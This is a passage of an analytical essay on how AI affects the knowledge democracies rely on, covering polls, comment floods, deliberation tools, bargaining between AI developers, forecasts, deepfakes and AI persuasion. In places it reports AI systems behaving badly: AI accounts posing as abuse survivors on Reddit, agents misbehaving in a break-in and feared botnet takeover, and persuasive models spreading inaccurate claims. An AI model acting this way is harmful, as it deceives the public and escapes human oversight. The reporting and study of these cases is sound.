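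The best measurement of actual contamination also comes from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the study, which found signs of non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers attributed them to old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood points out that outsiders can't test Prolific's detector. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a different problem, an international trade in which people lie about who they are to get paid for taking surveys.

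Contamination does more damage when a result is close. If 48% of 1,000 real people favour a limit on computing power, just over 40 fake supporters turn them into a majority. If 64% say that AI is moving too fast, it takes more than 280 fake opponents, over a fifth of the enlarged sample, to bring that below half. Contamination of 1% can shift a result by about one point at most, so it can't explain the American majority for slower AI. The surveys Roser compares are also better protected because their pollsters choose participants at random, so nobody can sign up a thousand invented people. However, a real participant can still let a chatbot answer.

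### Floods of comments

Anyone can reply to a public consultation, which makes it easier to corrupt than a random poll. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted millions in the names of real people, and one college student, using only simple software, had sent over 7 million under invented names. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for poor people. They made up more than half of the comments, and volunteers couldn't tell them from human ones. Weiss told the agency what he had done and asked it to withdraw them.

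Neither episode shows a flood changing a decision. The communications commission did repeal the rules, but its Republican majority already wanted to. The closest evidence of an effect on officials is an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators. The legislators answered the AI-written emails nearly as often as the human-written ones, with a gap of less than two percentage points. Replying takes up legislators' time, but a reply doesn't show that an email changed how they voted.

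*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop with three stages to help locate where such harms enter. In the input stage, citizens make demands through votes, comments, lawsuits and protests. In the processing stage, institutions weigh these demands and decide. In the feedback stage, institutions announce and explain their decisions, and citizens use what they learn to decide what to ask for next.

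Fake survey respondents enter at the input stage, where they change what the public seems to think. A flood of comments also enters there, but it does most of its damage in processing, because staff can read only so much. For example, an agency might be able to read 1,000 comments and receive 100 from each of ten groups. If one group uses AI to send 1,000 instead, the agency receives 1,900 and has to read a sample, so that group's share of its attention rises from 10% to 53%. The other groups then have good reason to do the same. Once they all do, each group's share is back to 10%, but nine in ten comments go unread, including comments people wrote themselves.

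Checking identities would stop one person from posing as a thousand, but it would solve only part of the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that officials have used a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared and knew something. If everyone has an AI ghostwriter, a well-argued letter no longer shows this, even when it comes from a real citizen with an honest opinion. The agency could use AI to sort the letters, but a biased sorter would silence some groups. A fee or a more complicated form would favour people with money and time. The feedback stage then suffers too, because citizens who can't tell whether anyone read their comments can't learn how to make a better case.

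The loop describes well what could go wrong, but it is weaker as evidence that AI has already done the damage, because the clearest example of an overwhelmed office involves no AI. After the 2020 election, activists overwhelmed local election offices with records requests, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

Fake personas could distort information about what people want without tampering with any official channel. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember their conversations, adapt to each community and create the appearance of a consensus. Politicians and voters who read their posts would misjudge what other voters want. Researchers at the University of Zurich have shown that part of this is feasible. Their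 AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum over several months, sometimes posing as trauma counsellors or abuse survivors, and the moderators learned about it only when the researchers told them. Nobody has yet traced a law or an election result to such a swarm, but a successful one would be hard to detect.

### Machines that look for common ground

The same technology can help people explain what they want. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known experiment in 2024. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher of public debate. Small groups of British participants considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote down an opinion, and the system drafted several statements to represent the whole group. It predicted how each member would rank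 the drafts and used those rankings to select the one that would win a group vote. The members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

More than 5,000 people took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and were less divided afterward. The human mediators were ordinary participants, though, so this doesn't show that the machine can outperform a trained mediator. The system also didn't check facts, and the participants never talked to each other. Bakker and others later used a similar method to merge the notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts, and people preferred the merged notes to the best existing ones about three-quarters of the time. Neither experiment required anybody to act on the result.

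Some governments have brought randomly chosen people together to discuss policy. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and invited about 450 of the people who replied to discuss online scams, including advertisements with AI-generated celebrities. They met in small video groups with an automated moderator. That July, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements, as the participants had wanted. The government was already keen to act, so the discussion may have strengthened its case for the law more than it changed its plans. In Belgium, 60 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends in 2024 writing nonbinding recommendations on AI for the European Union.

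A citizens' assembly in Paris shows how to make recommendations harder to ignore. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues) describes how its randomly selected members developed 43 ideas about homelessness, then worked with politicians and civil servants to turn them into a bill with 20 measures. Opposition parties were invited to every full session. The city council adopted the bill in July 2024, the first time a major political body had directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly. A city can set its own policy on homelessness, but no city or small country can decide the pace of AI development alone.

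Random selection also protects against fake participants, since the organisers choose whom to invite and then meet them. A government loses this protection if it decides that simulated citizens are good enough. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, two contributors to the collection, criticise projects that use people's data without their consent to simulate what they would say. Part of the Habermas Machine predicts people's preferences, but participants see the result and can reject it, whereas a government that consulted only the predictions would have nobody to tell it when they were wrong.

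### Agreement that hides a conflict

A system that rewards agreement may produce statements too vague to disagree with. In the October poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it very important that the government keep AI under human control. Hardly anyone wants the opposite, so the figure doesn't help a legislature choose between a limit on computing power, inspections and a promise from the companies. The choices become difficult where the parties differ, and the same poll found that they differ over competing with China and protecting the environment.

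In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI. But voters disagreed about who should oversee it, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Some of this disagreement is about trust more than AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in American data from 2023 that people who trusted the government were more likely to support regulation, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want AI development to slow down but also want the United States to develop it faster than China. A law could achieve both only if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead, or if China slows down too.

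Broad agreement is still useful. A legislature that knows almost everybody wants human control can stop debating whether to have it and concentrate on how to achieve it. The danger is that it publishes the agreed statement and discards the objections. In the Habermas Machine experiment, the revised statements gave extra weight to the minority's criticisms, which is encouraging, but a reader of the final text still couldn't tell which participants had made which concessions. Organisers could guard against this by publishing the strongest remaining objection with each statement, and by asking participants to choose between specific policies with the drawbacks of each listed.

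### Who gets heard

A government may have excellent polls and still listen to a small, organised group instead of the public. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large ones. Suppose an AI safety law would cost five companies $1 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $20 each. The public would gain $6 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, but each company would spend millions on lobbyists to stop the law, while few people would spend an afternoon writing a letter to gain $20.

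Lobbyists can give legislators information that polls can't provide, such as what an inspection would cost or which clause is impossible to comply with. They also have reason to exaggerate, and what a company asks for in private may differ from what it says in public. Vox reported that in 2023 OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law while publicly calling for regulation. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Vox that OpenAI tended to call for rules on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling.

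Money also buys attention from politicians. In a 2016 experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 US congressional offices for meetings and told some of them, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors. Members of Congress and their senior staff were more than three times as likely to attend those meetings. The evidence that money affects final decisions is more contested. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion surveys with policy outcomes on 1,779 questions. They found that ordinary Americans' preferences had almost no effect on policy after accounting for the preferences of the rich and of interest groups. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agree on most issues, so the middle class usually gets what it wants.

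Much of the campaign money spent on AI policy comes from people in the industry, who disagree with each other. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. Voters therefore hear more than one side, but illustrators and patients have no comparable fund.

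American politicians almost certainly know that most voters want AI to slow down, because pollsters have reported this for three years. But these polls don't show how many voters would accept higher prices or a later cure in return, or would vote against a representative who ignored their wishes. A donor's threat to fund an opponent is much more specific. Pollsters could make the public's wishes more specific too by including a trade-off in the question, as the Politico poll did for data centres.

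## Knowledge of shared prospects: forecasts and possible agreements

A legislature that knows the stakes and what everybody wants still has to find an agreement that everyone will sign. That was easy for the patients and illustrators, because exempting medical research took nothing from the illustrators. But AI companies want the same customers, and the United States and China both want the military lead, so a deal between rivals like these has to divide what they are competing for. Whether they can reach one depends partly on what each side expects to happen without it.

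### A prize of 100

States fight wars even though both sides could save money and lives by agreeing on the outcome beforehand. Fearon (1995) set out to explain why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and his model also applies to two AI developers. Suppose they compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profits from the next generation of models. The winner takes everything, and each developer loses 20 to rushed spending and accidents if they race. If each has a 50% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each. Any split from 31–69 to 69–31 would give both more than racing.

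Now suppose each developer believes its own chance of winning is 80%. Racing then seems worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 to each, so each demands at least 60, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. The true chances may still be even, in which case a deal would benefit both, but neither can see this. If they are equally optimistic, no deal is possible once each puts its chance above 70%, because each then wants more than half.

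Whether the developers can agree also depends on how dangerous they think a race would be. If each expected the harm to itself from racing to be 40 instead of 20, even the overconfident pair would demand only 40 each and could settle. Someone who wants a deal can therefore try to convince the developers that a race is dangerous, without having to convince them that they might lose it.

The model assumes that there is one true chance of each side winning, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks the last assumption usually holds, because rivals can pay each other, trade one issue against another or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did for construction contracts. The model also includes only the two parties. A split that suits two AI developers may be a bad deal for their customers, which is why competition law often forbids such arrangements.

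### Why rivals don't just compare notes

Two sides that both expect to win a war could, in principle, show each other their evidence. Fearon lists three reasons why their estimates might differ: emotional bias, the complexity of the question, and private information. Perfectly rational leaders would differ only because of private information, and they would gain by sharing it if that let them avoid war. But each side also wants a good deal, so it has reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

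In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. In the example above, Russia would have demanded nearly 80 and Japan 30, which add up to more than 100. Japan knew how much its army had improved and had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI developer with a secret training method has the same difficulty, because it might have to reveal the method to prove to a rival that it is about to pull ahead.

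True warnings can fail for the same reason. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was sure to be "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing, so the Germans learned little from it. Fearon concludes that a statement is informative only if someone who didn't mean it would lose something by making it.

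Even a side that understands all this may rationally risk a fight. Powell (2006) describes a trade-off between risk and return, since a more generous offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the side that makes it.

### Promises that nobody enforces

Fearon's second obstacle is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it remains even when nobody has secrets. In his version, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace.

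Suppose the developers agree on an even split, but a developer that secretly keeps racing gets a head start and wins 75% of the time. Cheating is then worth 75 − 20 = 55 to either of them, more than the 50 they get by keeping the agreement. No other split would hold either, because one developer would get less than 50. Now suppose inspectors would catch the cheating early enough to cut the cheater's chance of winning to 60%. Cheating would then be worth only 60 − 20 = 40, and any split between 40–60 and 60–40 would hold without anyone to enforce it.

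Knowledge can help with both obstacles, but overconfident rivals need better forecasts, while rivals who can't trust each other need to find out quickly when somebody cheats.

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, less than two months after signing the employee statement on slowing AI research, Anthropic's chief executive proposed an agreement of his own. In 2023, when others called for a pause, he had seen little use for the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been speeding up the development of AI since about the summer of 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misbehaving group of agents might do. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network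 of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His first step is for each company to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in the same way. Only this step binds Anthropic on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

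| Step | What the parties need to know | What somebody has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside each company | What the company has promised, and what would count as a breach | That the evaluators see training as well as finished models, and can report what they find |
| Limits among companies in democracies | How fast each rival is improving, and what limit it would accept | That no company exceeds the limit with models it hasn't released |
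| Agreement with authoritarian governments | What China would want in return, and how close its developers are | What is running in data centres that foreigners can't enter |

The first step requires the least knowledge about others, since a company can let evaluators in without knowing anything about its rivals. It also makes the other two steps more feasible, because it could shorten the time that cheating goes unnoticed. But it shortens that time only for those who hear what the evaluators find, and rivals may hear little of it. For example, most of the best evidence in METR's November report on Anthropic was redacted.

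The second step needs an agreed measure of progress and a numerical limit. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also thinks staying in control of AI would require a cap on the rate of progress, but according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one. The companies also need permission to talk. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. TheWrap cites a report in The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had quietly discussed a joint standards body, and that Altman expected to have to set it up without the US government's help.

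The third step is the hardest to check. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's two obstacles to the case of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), notes that satellites can show roughly how much computing power a data centre has, but not which algorithms it runs. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, written about an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that verification must work between rivals who don't trust each other, and suggests drawing on decades of arms control experience. Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* suggests tests that would confirm a limit without revealing how a system works. Such tests would help with Japan's problem in 1904, but both sides would first have to accept them. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global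 Security* that he saw little sign of any American–Chinese agreement on AI arms control.

Amodei also hopes that, with pacing, developers would not lose any commercial advantage and the United States would not lose any of its lead. In Fearon's terms, this is a proposed split that favours whoever is ahead. A Chinese developer that expects to catch up by 2028 would want something in return for staying behind.

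### Who agreed to what

Altman replied within hours that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, endorsed the call too. These replies were close to the earlier example of two chief executives on one stage. But only Anthropic and OpenAI made a specific promise, and it covered only evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek didn't answer TheWrap's questions, though in November Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, said the whole industry probably had to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

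Musk's support was heavily qualified. Outlook India reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Such an agreement would protect the public from misuse of a new model, but a company could still use the model internally to build the next one, which is the process Amodei wants to slow. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also warns that if developers built very powerful AI and delayed releasing it, there is a good chance that somebody would steal it, because developers' security is too weak.

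President Trump dismissed the concerns, telling reporters that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". The first remark implies that racing carries almost no risk, and the second implies that the gains from winning can't be shared. Anyone who believes both has no reason to negotiate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI. The voluntary White House Accord that Trump signed later that month set no limit on the pace of development.

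Others thought Amodei asked for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that companies would keep to any restraint, because commercial rivals rarely hold back. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

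### The stock-market listing

Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock-market listing in June and was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told TheWrap that investors were paying partly for Anthropic's reputation for safety and that the essay strengthened it. A slowdown could also prepare Wall Street for slower growth and lower spending.

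These motives are plausible, but a company that sincerely feared disaster would also want its listing to succeed. It is more useful to ask, as Fearon would, which parts of the proposal would be risky for a company that didn't mean it. Publishing an essay carries almost no risk, but letting outsiders watch how it trains its models is much riskier for a company that plans to race in secret, because they may catch it. So letting in evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than the rest of the essay, as long as Anthropic can't decide alone what they see or when they leave. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's own listing because of safety is harder to interpret. Delay gives up a chance to raise money, but a company worried about how investors would receive its listing might also have delayed.

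### Four forecasts

An agreement on pace also depends on what people expect from AI, and in November 2026 experts disagreed widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI to outperform the leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed its development. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reports that the project's researchers put the chance of AI able to automate virtually all office work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

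Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's findings and figures from AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used internal coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 worth in one summer.

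But AI's progress in mathematics influenced Patel most. AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He accepts that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new fields, but he thinks this hardly matters for AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a change improves its model, and it can measure that.

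In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI's abilities to improve quickly and consider AI transformative. But they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They also think that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. For instance, if AI designed a thousand new drugs next year, clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a safe way to shorten them.

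Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects full automation later than Patel does, with a median estimate of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. They differ mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computers and data, each improvement speeds up the next, and a decade of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this scenario is too weak.

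### What more facts would settle

Some of this disagreement arises because people don't know how much research AI already does alone or what might soon hold it back. The companies' own records could supply most of the missing facts.

The records can't show whether self-improvement would continue for long, because that hasn't happened yet. On this question, people disagree about how the world works. Suppose everyone sees a new result that is three times as likely if rapid self-improvement is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 50% should move to 75%, and someone who started at 20% should move to about 43%. Both would have reasoned correctly but would still be 32 points apart. Working at a leading AI company hasn't persuaded Erdil of Kokotajlo's view, which also suggests that secrecy only partly explains their disagreement.

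Tests can narrow such differences if people say beforehand what they expect. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests with newer models, and a series of papers from those models that satisfied expert reviewers would count against their view. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, a prediction that will be easy to check.

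It is harder to test which goals are worth measuring. The critic Cindy Wu objects that choosing a good measure, one that an AI can't satisfy by cheating, is most of the work of building general AI. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar game. Both know what current models can do, but they disagree about whether gains on these measures would carry over to everything else.

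People would still disagree about values even if all the relevant information were disclosed. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano says he thinks building AI as fast as possible would carry about a 50% risk of an AI takeover. Even if someone showed that the true figure was 5%, people would disagree about whether to accept that risk. Some would also object to machines running society, even if they ran it well.

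People with different forecasts can sign the same agreement. Suppose a law limits training runs only once independent evaluators find that AI is doing most of a company's research. Someone with Erdil's views would see the limit as little burden because they expect it to stay unused for years, while someone with Kokotajlo's views expects it to apply soon, when it would be most valuable. Differing forecasts block a deal when each rival expects to win, but they can make a conditional deal easier. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause, yet he and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a treaty. A conditional limit requires a trigger that everybody can observe, and Christiano would object that waiting is dangerous because people might not notice in time.

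### If the prize grows a thousandfold

The developers' prize stayed at 100 whatever they did, but AI might make the total to be shared much larger. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) argues that this could make rivals more willing to share, provided they understand the prospect in advance. "Paretotopian" describes futures in which almost everyone is better off and almost no one worse off. Drexler measures wealth on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts equally.

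Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50%, an equal split multiplies each country's holdings by 1.5, while a country that grabs 90% of the new total multiplies its own by 2.7. On the logarithmic scale, its gain is more than twice what it would get from an equal split. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split multiplies each country's holdings by 1,000, while grabbing 90% multiplies them by 1,800. The logarithmic gain from grabbing is then less than 10% larger than the gain from an equal split.

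Drexler admits in a footnote that, on a logarithmic scale, going from half to 90% of the total is worth exactly as much after the growth as before it. He answers that people judge from their present position, and care more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a fortune they don't yet have. His argument is stronger once we count the danger of a fight. If a failed grab leaves a country with only what it started with, a grab is worth trying after 50% growth when its chance of success is more than 41%, but after thousandfold growth the chance must be more than 92%.

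The argument fails if rivals care about their relative position. Suppose the two developers with equal chances each want only to be as far ahead of the other as possible. The cost of 20 no longer deters them, because both bear it equally. An even split is now the only one that neither would reject in favour of racing, and it leaves neither better off than racing would. If either developer were slightly overconfident, it would reject even that split, and a larger prize wouldn't help. Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

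A country may also care about its relative position because it wants to keep what it has. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that if the United States or China thought the other was close to superintelligence, it might fear subjugation, and that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. A promise to share the gains wouldn't reassure the country that was behind if the winner could later take everything back. Drexler believes countries could defend themselves even against a much richer rival, but he leaves the case for this to further work. Until someone makes that case convincingly, a government can accept the forecasts of abundance and still think it has to win.

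## Fabrication, persuasion and the cost of checking

A society can lose the use of knowledge it already has if people can no longer tell it from fabrications. Suppose that a week before parliament votes on the AI slowdown, a video appears in which a company's head of safety admits that a model escaped from a test. The video could justify the slowdown if it is real, but legislators should ignore it if it is fake. They have a week to find out whether it is real, while a forger may have needed only a few minutes to make it.

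AI has widened the gap between the effort of making a claim and the effort of checking it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models trying to change someone's mind made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, but checking all 37 claims at five minutes each would take about three hours.

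But AI has also made checking less work. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had an AI model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. At five minutes per claim, that would have taken one person about 20 years of full-time work. On a sample of the claims, the model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. This method works for claims about public facts, but it doesn't help much with the video, because no public record shows what the head of safety said in a private room.

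### A detector that is right nine times out of ten

Suppose legislators run the video through a detector that correctly classifies 90% of real clips and 90% of fake ones. How much they should trust the result depends on how common fakes are. The table shows how the detector would classify 1,000 clips in a country where 2% of clips are fake and in one where half are.

| | 2% of clips are fake | Half of clips are fake |
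|---|---|---|
| Fake clips the detector calls fake | 18 of 20 | 450 of 500 |
| Real clips the detector calls fake | 98 of 980 | 50 of 500 |
| Chance that a clip it calls fake is fake | 16% | 90% |
| Chance that a clip it calls real is fake | 0.2% | 10% |

In the first country, 98 of the 116 clips the detector flags as fake are real, because real clips far outnumber fake ones there. In the second, nine out of ten flagged clips are fake.

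That also helps liars, even though it sounds like an improvement. Suppose the video is real but the detector labels it fake, and the company says it is a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). A careful legislator should put the chance that the company is telling the truth at 16% in the first country and 90% in the second. Even if the detector labels the video real, the legislator in the second country should still see a 10% chance that it is fake, which may be enough for the company to get the vote postponed. These figures give the denial no weight, because the company would deny a real video too.

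The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. They expect false denials to become more persuasive as people learn how realistic fakes are, as the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains. The dividend depends on people's beliefs about how common fakes are, so warnings about deepfakes could increase it even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

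A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the first country, running it on the 116 suspect clips would leave about 26 flagged, 16 of them fake. But two detectors trained on similar examples will share many mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

Witnesses and independent recordings are often better evidence of whether an event happened than details within a single photo or recording. In 2024 a viral post claimed that photos of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake because the side of her plane didn't reflect the crowd. Atlantic Council (2024) points out that the plane stood at an angle, journalists had taken their own photos, and thousands of people were there. A recording of a remark in a private office is harder to check this way because no crowd or journalists were present.

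### Politicians who call the truth fake

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022 to test whether false denials work. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely called the report fake, while others saw no response. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents.

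Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support rose even among voters of the other party.

The denials failed against video in three of four tests. The version that blamed opponents
worked in the fourth, an experiment just after the November 2022 elections. Most of the experiments found no clear change in whether people believed the scandal, but when participants in the last one were asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 36%.

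Schiff and colleagues also found that calling the report fake earned more support than an apology, but not clearly more than a denial that didn't mention fake news. Much of the dividend may therefore come from denial itself, which is an old tactic. In a further experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

The failure against video is the most encouraging result but probably the most dated, because it comes from a time when making a convincing fake video still took some skill. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in early 2021 to 8% in late 2022. As people come to expect fake video, they may treat a recording more like a written report, which would make the head of safety's company harder to hold to account. Testing this would require repeating the video experiments with today's public.

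### What a chatbot can talk people into

Unlike a forged video, a chatbot can answer objections. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues (707 in total) with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In an average version of the experiment, the conversation moved opinions by about 9 points, and the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by about 16. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of their effect remained.

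Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point to its persuasive effect. Telling it to use a lot of facts and evidence helped much more. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, while the average was 16%.

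The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When one model was told to make up evidence, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce facts quickly starts to run out of true ones. Whatever the reason, a campaign that wants to win and doesn't care about accuracy will spread more false claims, even if it never sets out to lie.

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited AI to a debater's typing speed and message length, which suggests that it came from fitting more claims into a conversation. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, as their sense that the other side had made things up was almost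 unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

After five to ten months, AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring for slow debates, in which people have time to hear other arguments, but less so for a campaign's final week, when an effect only has to last until the vote.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. In the larger of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures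 came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A legislator who sees a petition on AI grow quickly may therefore be seeing better mobilisation of existing supporters rather than a change in public opinion.

All these participants were paid to take part. Getting millions of people to spend ten minutes discussing tax policy with a campaign's chatbot would be much harder.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

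The same ability can correct mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence aimed at each person's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that evidence couldn't change such beliefs because they met deep needs.

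Old conspiracy theories are easier to rebut because other people have already collected the evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) therefore tested AI conversations on new ones in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with conversations about something unrelated, and worked better than a list of the known facts. In the Trump case, where almost nobody knew anything about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

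This matters for crises like the one in Southport, where invented stories spread before official information arrived. But a fall of 7 points is modest, and the participants had agreed to a conversation, which people in an angry crowd may not do.

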